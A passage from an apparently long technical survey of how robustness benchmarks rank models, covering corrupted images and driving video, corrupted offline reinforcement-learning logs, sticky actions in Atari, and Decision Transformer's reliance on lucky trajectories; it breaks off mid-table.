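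They made similar changes to other corruptions. Camera motion blurs nearby objects more than distant ones, and defocus blurs each object according to how far it is from the focal distance. For photographs without depth measurements, a neural network estimates the distances. To keep severity roughly equal when a corruption had a direct counterpart in ImageNet-C, they adjusted its strength until both versions had the same average structural similarity to the clean pictures.

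Most of the ranking stayed the same after this change, but adding DeepAugment to AugMix helped much less on the 3D version. ANT, a method that trains on learned noise, had a lower mCE than AugMix on ImageNet-C but only about the same mCE on the 3D version. ANT's narrow lead over AugMix had also disappeared on the dissimilar corruptions, so part of its success on ImageNet-C probably comes from the three noise corruptions there.

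To check realism, Kar and colleagues compared their focus blur with that of Adobe After Effects, a professional program. One model's errors on the two correlated at 0.80, higher than for ImageNet-C's defocus blur. However, After Effects also simulates the blur, so this only shows that two artificial versions of the effect agree.

### Two trackers on one route

Geometry mattered more in a study of camera tracking. A simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) system estimates a camera's path from its video while mapping the surroundings. It estimates each position partly from earlier ones, so errors can accumulate. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) compared two neural-network systems. DPVO follows a limited number of small image patches over short stretches of video, while DROID-SLAM matches points across the whole image and repeatedly corrects the entire path.

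The researchers applied 23 corruptions at five severities to one driving video from the KITTI dataset. Thirteen were simple image-level effects such as blur, noise and contrast, seven came from the 3D set, including its fog, and three combined two effects. After aligning and scaling the estimated and true paths, they measured the typical distance in metres between the estimated and true positions. They compared the systems wherever they had results for both.

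DPVO had the lower error in 30 of 43 image-level settings. DROID-SLAM had the lower error in all 33 settings from the 3D set and in 14 of 15 combined settings. Which system a benchmark favoured would therefore have depended on whether it used only image-level effects or only 3D effects.

Results on real driving videos from another dataset, 4Seasons, agreed with those on the combined corruptions in two of three conditions. The synthetic margins in the table are averages over the five severities.

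| Synthetic condition | Lower error | Real condition | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 17.96 m | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM, by 16.40 m |
| Fog and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 2.27 m | Cloudy winter morning | DROID-SLAM, by 5.15 m |
| Brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 5.51 m | Cloudy evening | DPVO, by 10.85 m |

The researchers attribute the evening result to what the synthetic version leaves out, such as headlights, automatic exposure and uneven lighting. Yet the simplest corruptions, brightness and contrast on their own, had favoured DPVO at every severity tested, as the real evening did, while the more elaborate ones gave the wrong result.

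The evidence is limited. The synthetic results all come from one route, with one run per condition, and the real ones from four videos, including one in ordinary daylight for reference. Coin flips would match at least two of the three real conditions half the time. The real videos also differ in route, camera and traffic. On clean KITTI videos, DPVO was much better on one route and DROID-SLAM on another, so the evening reversal could come from the route rather than the light.

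Geometry may not explain the 33 wins either. Some of them were under sensor noise and low light, which are among the few corruptions in the 3D set that do not use distance. The simple and 3D sets also contain mostly different kinds of corruption, and some of the corrupted videos use only part of the original frames. Isolating the effect of geometry would require comparing uniform and distance-dependent versions of the same fog on the same frames.

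The study is more convincing on how the systems fail. Thomas and colleagues also tested ORB-SLAM2, an older system that tracks hand-designed features. It returned no usable path in 26 of 63 image-level attempts, including every recorded attempt with Gaussian noise or snow. DPVO and DROID-SLAM always returned a path, but it was often more than 100 metres off under the 3D and combined corruptions. A car can switch to another sensor when its tracker stops, but a wrong position may go undetected. Averaging the error over completed paths would hide this difference.

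### Rankings at different severities

Severity can also affect rankings. In the SLAM study, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 to 87.9 metres as artificial rain increased from the mildest level to the heaviest, so a higher severity setting isn't always harder.

ImageNet-C's mCE adds up the errors at all five severities, which can hide changes in how classifiers rank between mild and heavy damage. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in more than 40 classifiers. They used an image generator to create pictures of 100 ImageNet classes, then gradually increased one of 14 effects, such as snow, fog or a painting style. For each picture, they also recorded the failure point, the lowest effect strength at which a classifier misclassified it.

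The models' ranking stayed the same as the cartoon style got stronger, but it changed with the strength of the painting style. Under the painting style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than its competitors at low strength and more at high strength. Averaging over the severities would hide the fact that the better choice depends on strength. Failures under snow increased gradually, while many failures under the cartoon style occurred at about the same strength. One possible reason is that ImageNet has a comic book class, which a classifier may choose once a picture looks enough like a cartoon.

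For weather, Dünkel and colleagues compared ResNet-50's accuracy on generated pictures with its accuracy on real photographs from the OOD-CV dataset. Accuracy on the generated pictures stayed near 95% when the weather effects were weak, then declined as they got stronger, most of all in fog. Even at the highest strength tested, it was higher than on the real photographs. They attribute the difference partly to the quality and size of the real photographs. Because the comparison used only one network, it can't show whether generated weather ranks classifiers correctly.

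### Questions about driving videos

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about driving videos. One question might be whether the car stopped for a red light. Some videos had artificial rain, snow, fog or darkness, and others were recorded in the real conditions. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat Cosmos-Reason2, a model of the same size, in all four synthetic conditions, by margins ranging from about 0.5 points in fog to 3.7 in snow. It lost to Cosmos-Reason2 in all four real conditions.

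The synthetic and real videos show different scenes and come with different questions, so the weather may explain little of the reversal. Cosmos-Reason2 might simply be better at the questions in the real set. A fairer test would ask the same questions about the same route in clear and bad weather, and compare how much each model's score drops.

Artificial weather can be useful for training even when it is a poor way to rank models. When He and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3.5-9B, on their synthetic videos, its accuracy on the real ones rose from 76.7% to 81.1%. Some of the gain may come from practice with driving scenes and this style of question rather than from the artificial weather.

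## Corrupted records in offline reinforcement learning

An offline reinforcement learning method learns how to act from a log of past steps. Unlike an image classifier, which judges each picture separately, it estimates how good a step was using the log's record of what happened next. One wrong entry can therefore distort what the method learns about many other steps.

Since 2023, several groups have tested offline reinforcement learning methods with the same corruption model, which damages individual entries in the log at random. The methods' ranking has depended heavily on which entries the researchers damaged, how they stored the log and how they set up the competing methods.

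### Damaging a robot's log

Each record, called a transition, has four elements (s, a, r, s′). The state s contains readings such as joint angles and speeds, the action a gives the forces applied to the joints, the reward r is the score for that step, and s′ is the next state. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot gets more reward the faster it moves forward, and the run ends if it falls.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, used logs from Hopper and two other simulated robots, Walker2d and Halfcheetah. Each log has between 200,000 and 400,000 transitions, recorded while another program was learning to control the robot, so clumsy and skilled runs are mixed. In each test, they picked 30% of the transitions at random and damaged one of the four elements:

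- state: ŝ = s + λ·std(s)
- action: â = a + λ·std(a)
- reward: r̂ = a random number between −30 and 30
- next state: ŝ′ = s′ + λ·std(s′)

Here std(s) is the standard deviation of each reading across the log, and λ holds a separate random number between −1 and 1 for each reading. If a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians, the noise shifts it by up to 0.2 radians in either direction. The researchers trained each method on the corrupted log and tested the resulting policy (the rule for choosing actions) in a clean simulator. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert.

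The reward rule is harsher because small reward errors did little harm. An expert Hopper earns about three points per step, so a false reward of 25 is a very large error. The researchers made the corruption milder for the AntMaze maze tasks, where the methods were more sensitive to noise, limiting the shift in states to 0.3 standard deviations and damaging only 20% of the transitions. In both cases they chose the severity based on its effect on the algorithms, not on the size of errors in real logs.

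### How RIQL limits the damage

Many offline methods learn two kinds of value. V(s) estimates the total future reward from state s, with later rewards counting slightly less, and Q(s, a) estimates the total if the robot first takes action a. The method trains Q to match the target

r + γV(s′),

where γ is 0.99. A wrong next state makes the target wrong even if the reward is right. The error can then spread to V(s), and from there to the targets for earlier steps.

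Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns its policy by imitating logged actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q − V)), so actions that turned out better than usual for their state get more weight. IQL had the highest average score of the six existing methods in the main comparison, at 43.6. Its imitation step seems to be the main reason, because the score fell almost to zero when Yang and colleagues replaced that step with a search for the action with the highest Q.

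Noise in the next state still defeated IQL, which scored 1.3 on Hopper. This noise gave the targets heavy tails, with a few values very far from the rest. The researchers' own method, RIQL, makes three changes to IQL. It first normalises every reading by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. It then replaces the squared error between Q and its target with the Huber loss,

x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise.

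As in Huber's M-estimator, an error beyond δ pulls no harder on the estimate as it grows. With δ = 1, an error of 20 costs 13 times as much as an error of 2, compared with 100 times under squared error. (The paper's discussion of settings describes a small δ as close to squared error, but under this formula a large one is.)

RIQL's third change is to train three or five Q networks and use a low quantile of their estimates, such as the second-lowest of five. IQL trains two and uses the lower estimate. Networks tend to disagree about damaged records, as they do about truly unpredictable outcomes, so taking the lower estimate gives these records low values and little weight in the imitation step. Under next-state noise, however, always taking the minimum drove the estimates further and further down.

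RIQL raised the average score from 43.6 to 60.0. But Yang and colleagues chose its settings from 24 combinations, separately for each robot and each damaged element, and someone with a damaged log would seldom know which element was damaged. Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because RIQL also scored highest when Yang and colleagues damaged all four elements in the same log.

They also proved a limit on how much corruption can worsen IQL's performance. The corruption term in this limit is proportional to √(ζ/N), where N is the number of records and ζ is the total amount of corruption. It vanishes in large logs only if ζ grows more slowly than N, which they call a mild assumption. Their protocol doesn't meet this assumption, because with 30% of records damaged, a log ten times as long contains ten times as much corruption. More data therefore can't remove this term, just as it can't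 remove the median's error under adversarial corruption.

### Six methods on Hopper

The table gives scores on Hopper under random noise. Behaviour cloning copies the actions in the log and ignores their results. EDAC and CQL learn the values of actions and lower the values of those that the log does not cover. Decision Transformer predicts the next action from a sequence of recent steps.

| Method | State noise | Action noise | Reward noise | Next-state noise |
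|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 21.5 | 22.8 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 100.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| CQL | 42.8 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 0.8 |
| IQL | 52.0 | 76.3 | 69.7 | 1.3 |
| RIQL | 62.4 | 90.6 | 84.8 | 51.5 |
| Decision Transformer | 65.2 | 15.5 | 78.0 | 65.2 |

EDAC matched an expert under action noise but scored almost nothing under next-state noise. Decision Transformer came last under action noise and first under state and next-state noise. A benchmark that corrupted only one element of the data could therefore put either method at the top or the bottom, depending on which element it was.

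Some of the apparent robustness comes from the design of the test. Behaviour cloning has identical scores under reward and next-state noise because it doesn't use rewards or next states. Yang and colleagues report that random corruption lowered its average score by only 0.4%, but half of the tests could not have affected it.

The ranking of the methods also changed with severity. When the noise in Hopper's states was doubled, IQL's score rose from 52.0 to 69.7 and RIQL's fell from 62.4 to 55.8. This reversal may be due to chance, because each setting had only four training runs and scores varied widely between runs.

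### Adversarial errors in randomly chosen records

Yang and colleagues also ran an adversarial version of each test. They trained an EDAC agent on the clean log and searched for the shift, again within one standard deviation, that most reduced the agent's value estimate. For rewards, they reversed the sign. They still chose the 30% of records to damage at random, so this adversary is weaker than the one in robust statistics, which also chooses the samples. The search targeted EDAC's estimates even when they were testing another method.

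Every method had a lower average score under adversarial errors than under random ones, but some individual scores were higher. When the errors were in Hopper's states, CQL scored below IQL and RIQL under random errors (42.8, against 52.0 and 62.4) but well above them under adversarial errors (78.0, against 32.8 and 50.8). The paper does not explain CQL's higher score, but the search may have pushed the damaged states towards low-value situations, such as a falling robot, that rarely arise under a good policy.

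The reward results are easier to explain. EDAC and SQL, a method related to IQL, did better with reversed rewards than with random ones on all three robots. On Walker2d, EDAC scored 57.3 with reversed rewards and 4.3 with random ones. If the true reward is r, the average recorded reward is

0.7r + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7r with random rewards, and 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r with reversed ones.

Both rules shrink every average reward by a constant factor, so the best policy remains the best, much as uniform label flips leave the best classifier unchanged. But the random rule produces much more scatter. For a true reward of 3, the recorded rewards have a standard deviation of about 9.6 under the random rule and 2.7 under the reversal. The random test was therefore more severe for methods that are sensitive to scatter.

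An adversary who could also choose which records to corrupt would be much more dangerous. For example, reversing the reward on every fast step could alter the same share of the log, 30%, but make slow movement look best.

### One reading stored twice

In a log of transitions, each sensor reading normally appears twice, first as the next state of one record and then as the state of the following record. The protocol corrupts only one copy. Suppose Hopper's height is 1.20, 1.22 and 1.25 metres at three successive steps, so the first record runs from 1.20 to 1.22 and the second from 1.22 to 1.25. Next-state noise might change the 1.22 in the first record to 1.31, while the second record still starts at 1.22. A faulty sensor could not cause this mismatch, because it took the reading only once.

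The second copy also makes the damage easy to undo. If only next states are wrong and the records are still in order, an analyst can replace each next state with the starting state of the following record. This requires no learning and repairs everything except the last step of each run. The value-based methods don't use this repair because they treat the records as separate examples. If the noise affected 30% of states and 30% of next states independently, the two copies would conflict for 51% of readings, including 9% for which both were wrong.

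Yang and colleagues defend their choice by saying they wanted to measure how vulnerable each element is. They add that errors can arise while a computer stores, transmits or loads the records, when both copies already exist. This reasonably describes a storage fault, but they also cite noisy sensors in their introduction as a reason for the work. They leave errors that affect both copies to future research.

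### Sequences in place of separate steps

In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) stored each run as a single sequence, called a trajectory, in which every reading appears once. When they split a damaged trajectory into transitions for the value-based methods, the wrong reading appeared in both transitions that included it, as it would after a sensor error.

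This changes the meaning of a 30% corruption rate. If 30% of readings are wrong, 1 − 0.7² = 51% of transitions contain at least one wrong state, compared with 30% under the earlier protocol.

Decision Transformer already used sequences. In this study it predicted each action from up to 20 steps of states, actions and "returns-to-go", which are the sums of the rewards from each step to the end of the run. More than 999 in 1,000 windows of 20 steps would have at least one damaged state, but the sound readings in a window can help make up for the damaged ones. The method also avoids targets of the form r + γV(s′), so an error cannot spread from one value estimate to another.

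Adding up rewards also cancels much of the random reward noise. Every Halfcheetah run in the log has 1,000 steps, and an expert's run earns about 12,000. Replacing 300 of a run's rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30 gives the total an error with a standard deviation of about 300. If a faulty scoring system instead added 17 points, about the typical size of the random errors, to each of those 300 rewards, the total would be 5,100 too high.

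The next table compares RIQL and Decision Transformer in the two studies, using the full logs and averaging over the three robots.

| Damaged element | RIQL, 2023 study | Decision Transformer, 2023 study | RIQL, 2024 study | Decision Transformer, 2024 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 39.4 | 51.1 | 22.7 | 42.1 |
| Next state | 57.6 | 51.1 | same as state | same as state |
| Action | 72.7 | 20.7 | 57.8 | 52.4 |
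| Reward | 70.5 | 60.9 | 60.4 | 52.3 |
| *Average* | 60.0 | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.9 |

RIQL's 14-point lead in the first study became a deficit of about two points in the second. The new storage format explains part of the change, because it made state errors harder for RIQL and removed the separate next-state test, where RIQL had done well. But the largest change came under action noise, where Decision Transformer's score rose from 20.7 to 52.4 even though both studies corrupted actions in the same way.

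The likely cause is the setup of Decision Transformer. Xu and colleagues chose its window length and number of layers after testing how these affected its robustness. They also trained RIQL for a third as many steps as its designers did, and acknowledge that it may need more training on the full logs. The change in ranking therefore can't be attributed to the storage format alone.

### A tenth of the data

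Decision Transformer had a clearer lead when data were scarce. Xu and colleagues kept 10% of the runs for the three robots, which left 20 runs for Halfcheetah. They also used 1% of a set of expert demonstrations by a simulated robot hand, and full logs from a simulated kitchen. The table gives averages over random errors in states, actions and rewards.

| Tasks | Behaviour cloning | RIQL | Decision Transformer |
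|---|---|---|---|
| Three robots | 9.1 | 13.7 | 21.2 |
| Kitchen | 25.3 | 35.4 | 33.6 |
| Robot hand | 58.9 | 38.9 | 80.6 |
| *All tasks* | 31.1 | 29.3 | 45.1 |

Overall, RIQL did slightly worse than behaviour cloning, which the researchers take as a sign that value-based methods are weak when data are limited. But RIQL beat behaviour cloning on the robot and kitchen tasks, and on the kitchen tasks it also scored slightly higher than Decision Transformer. It fell behind overall because of the hand tasks, where every demonstration came from an expert and copying was a good strategy.

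The researchers then added three techniques to Decision Transformer to make Robust Decision Transformer (RDT). One randomly blanks out parts of the model's internal description of each input during training, so that it relies less on any single feature. Another gives each action and reward a weight of exp(−βδ²), where δ is the network's prediction error. With β = 1, an error of 1 gets a weight of 0.37 and an error of 2 gets 0.02. Like Co-teaching with image labels, this weighting assumes that wrong entries are hard to predict.

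Halfway through training, RDT also starts to correct the log. It computes

z = (δ − mean of δ)/(standard deviation of δ)

for each entry and replaces those with an unusually high z with the network's prediction. In a test with action noise, 80% to 90% of the actions flagged at that point were truly damaged. RDT raised the average from 45.1 to 57.8. But the researchers corrected actions only when they had damaged actions, and rewards only when they had damaged rewards, so RDT also relied on information that a user would often lack.

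RDT does not correct states, the element that a faulty sensor is most likely to damage. The kitchen task's states have 60 dimensions, while its actions have nine, and training the network to also predict states lowered its scores on the kitchen and hand tasks.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

A method can also seem robust to reward errors because it hardly depends on the rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on logs whose rewards had all been set to zero, replaced with random numbers between 0 and 1, or reversed in sign. On Hopper, policies trained on these wrong rewards often did better than the behaviour in the log, and a few did better than policies trained on the true rewards.

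They attribute this to both the algorithms and the data. Offline methods are usually pessimistic: they assign low values to situations the log does not cover. In effect, they look for the policy with the highest recorded reward among those that stay in situations the log covers for a long time. Hopper's runs end when the robot falls, so staying in those situations for longer generally means staying upright and moving. If nearly every policy that does this is good, the recorded rewards make little difference.

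Li and colleagues illustrate this with a grid containing a key and some lava. Logged trajectories end early if they touch the lava but can stay at the key indefinitely. A pessimistic learner is biased towards the long trajectories and reaches the key under all three kinds of wrong reward. Behaviour cloning fails because it copies the bad trajectories too.

The effect is strong in several Hopper and Walker2d logs, where longer runs score higher, but weaker in the mixed logs that Yang and colleagues used for their main tests, because these contain many ways to stay upright. Most Halfcheetah logs don't help in this way, because all runs have the same length and only the expert log consists of uniformly good behaviour.

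Yang and colleagues also tested logs in which half of the data came from an expert, and these may be more affected. With 30% random rewards, CQL, SQL, IQL and RIQL all scored between 104 and 113 on Walker2d, compared with 34 to 83 on the mixed log. The expert data alone could explain much of this improvement. The survival instinct is an unlikely explanation for CQL's scores, because CQL almost completely failed on the Walker2d logs when Li and colleagues made every reward wrong. It probably learned from the 70% of rewards that were still correct.

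Li and colleagues recommend training each method on wrong rewards as a control. They estimate how much a log helps by

bias = J*/(J* − J_worst),

where J* is the best achievable score and J_worst is the lowest true score that a method reaches with the three kinds of wrong reward. If J* is 100, a worst score of 80 gives a bias of 5 and a worst score of 0 gives a bias of 1. A test of reward noise says more about the method when this number is close to 1. Raising the noise until methods fail, as in the ±30 rule, does not show how much of their earlier success came from the log.

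### Later versions of the protocol

Other groups have kept the protocol's basic rule but changed how the data are stored or the stage at which errors occur. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the four separate elements to test a method called TRACER. TRACER estimates a range of possible values for each action and gives less weight to records where this range is wide. The paper names sensor failures as a cause of corruption, but in the four-element setup an error in a next state leaves the other copy of the same reading intact.

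In *ADG*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) stored each reading once but kept the uniform noise. Their method repairs the log with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. It first identifies the damaged records, then trains a second model on the remaining records to restore the damaged ones. The theory behind the detector assumes Gaussian noise, so the experiments with uniform noise test the detector slightly outside that assumption. Both kinds of noise are still independent from record to record.

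Liu and colleagues also tried removing the damaged records and training on what was left. Scores stayed below those from the clean log, especially with 10% of the data, and sequence models stopped working because the runs had gaps. Even a perfect filter therefore cannot fully repair a log with scattered errors. If the same number of errors were confined to a few runs, a filter could drop those runs and leave the others intact.

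He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, extended the protocol to agents that first learn from a log and then keep learning by acting. They found that corruption makes the policy give some probability to many poor actions, which wastes time during exploration. Their method, RPEX, makes such actions less likely and improved performance by about 13.6% over the approach it builds on.

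In these tests, the agent receives correct readings while it acts, and errors enter only when the computer saves the experience. A robot with a failing sensor would act on the false readings, so the fault would change its behaviour as well as its log. The protocol used for RPEX does not include the effect on behaviour.

### Faults that last

Some researchers treat whole trajectories as the unit of corruption. Xu and colleagues cite work on rewards and dynamics that change between trajectories, and on certifying how many poisoned trajectories a method can tolerate. The choice of unit matters, as it does with the cells and rows of a table. If 30% of steps are wrong, practically every trajectory of 1,000 steps contains errors, whereas corrupting 30% of trajectories leaves the other 70% clean.

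Faults can also last for part of a run. If a sensor reads too high by a constant amount for 300 consecutive steps out of 1,000, its error changes only twice, when the fault begins and when it ends. If random noise instead damages 300 scattered steps, the error changes between about half of all neighbouring readings, or about 510 times. The corruption rate is 30% in both cases, but a method that looks for sudden jumps has far fewer to detect when the fault is continuous.

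The protocol has no constant offsets, so we can only infer how these methods would handle one. If the device that records a joint's force always added 0.1, RDT would learn to predict actions that include the extra 0.1, and its prediction errors would be no larger than on a clean log. Because z would not change, RDT would correct nothing, and the policy would apply too much force. If only some runs had the offset, the network could detect it from the previous actions in the window and learn to include it in its predictions.

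Outlier tests can miss frequent errors even when the network cannot recognise them. Suppose 30% of entries have the same large prediction error and the rest have none. The wrong entries then have a z-score of √(0.7/0.3), or about 1.5, however large the error is. A common rule that flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean would miss all of them.

RIQL would probably do no better at finding the fault. A moderate constant offset need not create the extreme targets that the Huber loss is meant to handle, and there is no particular reason for Q networks trained on the same wrong readings to produce different estimates. The theoretical guarantee for the Huber loss also assumes that the errors in the targets average zero, which an offset can violate.

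Normalisation would hide an offset c in a state reading completely, because it raises the reading and the mean by the same amount:

(s + c) − (μ + c) = s − μ.

The training data would then look exactly like clean data. In a clean simulator, however, the policy would still subtract μ + c, so each reading would seem too low by c. If the robot kept the same faulty sensor, the two errors would cancel and the policy would work normally. The harm from a lasting fault depends on whether the fault remains when the policy is used, and a benchmark that always tests in a clean simulator covers only the case where the fault is gone.

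Checking the records for physical consistency can reveal some of these faults. Hopper's state includes both joint angles and joint speeds, and the change in an angle between two records should match the recorded speed. An offset in a speed sensor breaks this match at every step, but an offset in an angle sensor doesn't affect the change in angle between records, so finding it would take a second instrument or a known reference position.

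## Randomness that belongs to the environment, not to the data

In the tests on corrupted robot logs, the simulator behaved predictably and only the records were wrong. In a real log, a surprising entry may be a correct record of a rare event. Ignoring surprising entries limits the harm from bad data but can hide a real risk.

### A rare loss or a recording error

Suppose a log covers two actions. The safe one always pays 5. The risky one pays 10 in 95% of its records and −300 in the other 5%. The median of the risky payoffs is 10, and their mean is

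0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−300) = −5.5.

The median is the right measure of the action's value if a faulty program wrote the −300s and the true reward was 10 every time, but the mean is right if the losses really happened.

| | The −300s are errors | The −300s are real |
|---|---|---|
| True average of the risky action | 10 | −5.5 |
| Better choice | Risky | Safe |
| Cost per choice of using the wrong guide | 5 | 10.5 |

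More records of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, because both predict exactly the same data. In Huber's notation, P₀ could be a constant 10 with ε at 5%, or the whole mixture with ε at zero. Using a robust estimator assumes the first description, while using the plain mean assumes the second. If q is the probability that the losses are real, the risky action is worth 10 − 15.5q on average, so it is better only if q is below about 32%.

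The value of q has to come from outside the payoff column. A real loss of 300 usually leaves other traces, such as a lower account balance at the next step, while a typing mistake in that column does not.

Methods built for corrupted logs tend to pull value estimates toward the median. A Huber loss like RIQL's, with δ = 1, would value the risky action at about 9.95. Outlier rules have the same bias. A rule that flags prediction errors more than three standard deviations above average would flag all of the risky action's rare losses, because their z-score is √(0.95/0.05), or about 4.4. This bias looks like robustness on a benchmark where every large surprise is a corruption the designer injected.

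### Memorising an Atari game

Many simulators have the opposite problem, because they contain almost no randomness. The Arcade Learning Environment, a standard test of reinforcement learning, runs dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a console with no source of random numbers. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that almost every game starts in the same state, and that the same joystick moves always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a good sequence of moves and ignoring the screen.

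Some of these researchers had built a method called the Brute that does this. It stores the sequences it has tried in a branching tree, along with their rewards. It needs to try each move only once, since the result never changes. It then repeats the best sequence found so far, occasionally making a random move to search for a better one. In a 2015 comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

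One common remedy was to begin each test game with a random number of "no-ops", steps on which the agent does nothing. The game is still deterministic after that, so with up to 30 no-ops, an agent that memorises action sequences needs at most 31 of them. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well with random no-op starts, and that no-ops have no effect in the game Freeway.

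"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" proposed "sticky actions". On every frame, the emulator repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 and otherwise carries out the new one. A memorised sequence with 20 changes of action then has about a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of running exactly as planned.

The table gives average scores without and with sticky actions after 50 million frames of training. DQN estimates each action's value with a neural network, and Sarsa does so with hand-designed image features.

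| Game | Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute went from first to last on Asterix and Space Invaders. DQN's scores changed by at most 11%, which suggests it had learned to react to the screen. Sarsa's scores fell by up to 19%, which put it behind DQN on Space Invaders, where it had held a small lead.

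Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone had found a similar reversal in 2015, across 61 games. An agent trained without randomness did better in the deterministic emulator than one trained with some, but its performance fell sharply when they added mild randomness to the test.

Sticky actions are part of the environment, not errors in the data. If the log reads "left" while the paddle keeps moving right, the log correctly records the command, and the agent will face the same stickiness when it plays again. In the action-noise tests on robot logs, the robot carried out its command and the researchers changed the record afterwards. The log entries could look identical in both cases, but a learner should adapt to a mismatch caused by sticky actions and ignore one caused by changes to the record.

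### Sticky actions and real delays

A sticky action resembles a button that sometimes responds late. The chance that the old action continues for exactly k extra frames is

0.25ᵏ × 0.75.

The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds at the console's 60 frames per second.

Real equipment can be much slower. For *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that watches an Atari screen through a camera and moves a real joystick. The joystick responds about 165 milliseconds, or ten frames, after the screen changes, not counting the time a neural network needs to choose an action. Sticky actions would produce a delay that long about once in a million times. The game also continues while the agent computes, whereas a standard simulator waits.

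The robot's delay is also fairly constant, while sticky actions vary from frame to frame. A fixed delay forces an agent to act on where the ball will be, whereas under sticky actions it can cancel a command at any moment by sending a new one. Machado and colleagues compare sticky actions with a random delay in Q*bert, a game in which the player loses a life by jumping off a pyramid. Under sticky actions, an agent that stops sending the jump before it reaches the edge will probably survive. Under a random delay, the old command continues until the delay ends. Machado and colleagues considered using real communication delays but objected that results would then differ between computers.

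In preliminary Atari results from *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent without delay scored 21.4 on Boxing, while one whose network took time to compute scored 2.8. On Space Invaders, the delayed agent scored slightly higher, 412 to 386. The networks were not identical and each score is an average of three runs, but the effect of a delay clearly varies between games.

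Javed and colleagues trained agents directly on their robot in six games, for about 145 hours in total, without human intervention. They found that even small differences between training conditions and conditions in use could make a policy much worse. Sticky actions don't include this kind of variation, because the probability of repeating an action is the same in training and testing.

### Other kinds of randomness in Atari

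Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) argue in *STORI* that robustness to sticky actions need not carry over to other kinds of uncertainty. They modified four Atari games so that actions fail, outside events interfere, the rules change partway through or part of the screen disappears. They then trained DreamerV3 and STORM, two methods that learn a "world model" to predict what the game will do next.

| Version of Breakout | DreamerV3 | STORM |
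|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 60.7 | 24.2 |
| A random action replaces 30% of actions | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| 25% of hits on blocks do not count | 13.8 | 16.4 |
| The ball is visible on only part of its path | 10.7 | 12.1 |

DreamerV3 led by a wide margin in the standard game but trailed STORM in these three versions and in the three others tested. However, its score in the standard game is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 42 over three runs. The experiments replaced actions at random instead of repeating them, so they do not test sticky actions directly.

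The test in Bank Heist, a driving game about robbing banks, was closer to the rare-loss example. The researchers added a 0.1% chance per step that the player jumps to another city. Over 1,000 steps, the variance of the real game rose by about 300, while the variance predicted by either model rose by less than 0.02. In effect, the models had learned that the jump does not happen. The gap is a rough estimate because 1,000 steps contain only about one jump on average.

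An agent can also score well in a random game by avoiding the randomness. In another version of Bank Heist, city blocks were invisible 75% of the time. DreamerV3 averaged 850 points against STORM's 43, mainly by staying near the city gates and robbing the banks close to them. The researchers regard this as a shortcut rather than evidence that DreamerV3 copes well with missing information.

### Luck in high-return trajectories

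Decision Transformer coped well with some kinds of noise in robot logs, but it has a weakness that those tests could not reveal. A user specifies a desired return, and the network predicts the action that usually accompanied such a return in the log. In the example of the risky and safe actions, every trajectory that earned 10 used the risky action. A user who asks for 10 therefore always gets the risky action, which returns −5.5 on average.

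Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that more data does not cure this. In their simplest task, the log contains three actions in equal numbers. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Among the trajectories that earned 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third the gamble, so imitating them earns

(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

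Always taking the safe action would earn 1. The imitator fails because the losing gambles are missing from the trajectories it copies.

They also proved when imitation of this kind is reliable. For a target return z, the condition is

P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, return = z),

where the history includes the action just taken. In other words, selecting trajectories by their return must not change the apparent odds of what the environment does. The risky action violates this, because it pays 10 in 95% of all its trajectories but in 100% of those selected for earning 10.

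In a deterministic simulator, the condition always holds. Each action has only one possible result, so repeating the actions that earned a high return earns it again. Most standard tests of offline methods, including the simulated robots and Atari games, are deterministic or nearly so, and therefore don't expose this problem. Adding noise to the log doesn't expose it either if the policy still runs in a predictable simulator.

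Paster and colleagues therefore built tests with random outcomes. Besides the gambling task, they used a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048 and a game of Connect Four against an opponent that fails to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time. The table gives each method's best average result, out of a maximum of 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
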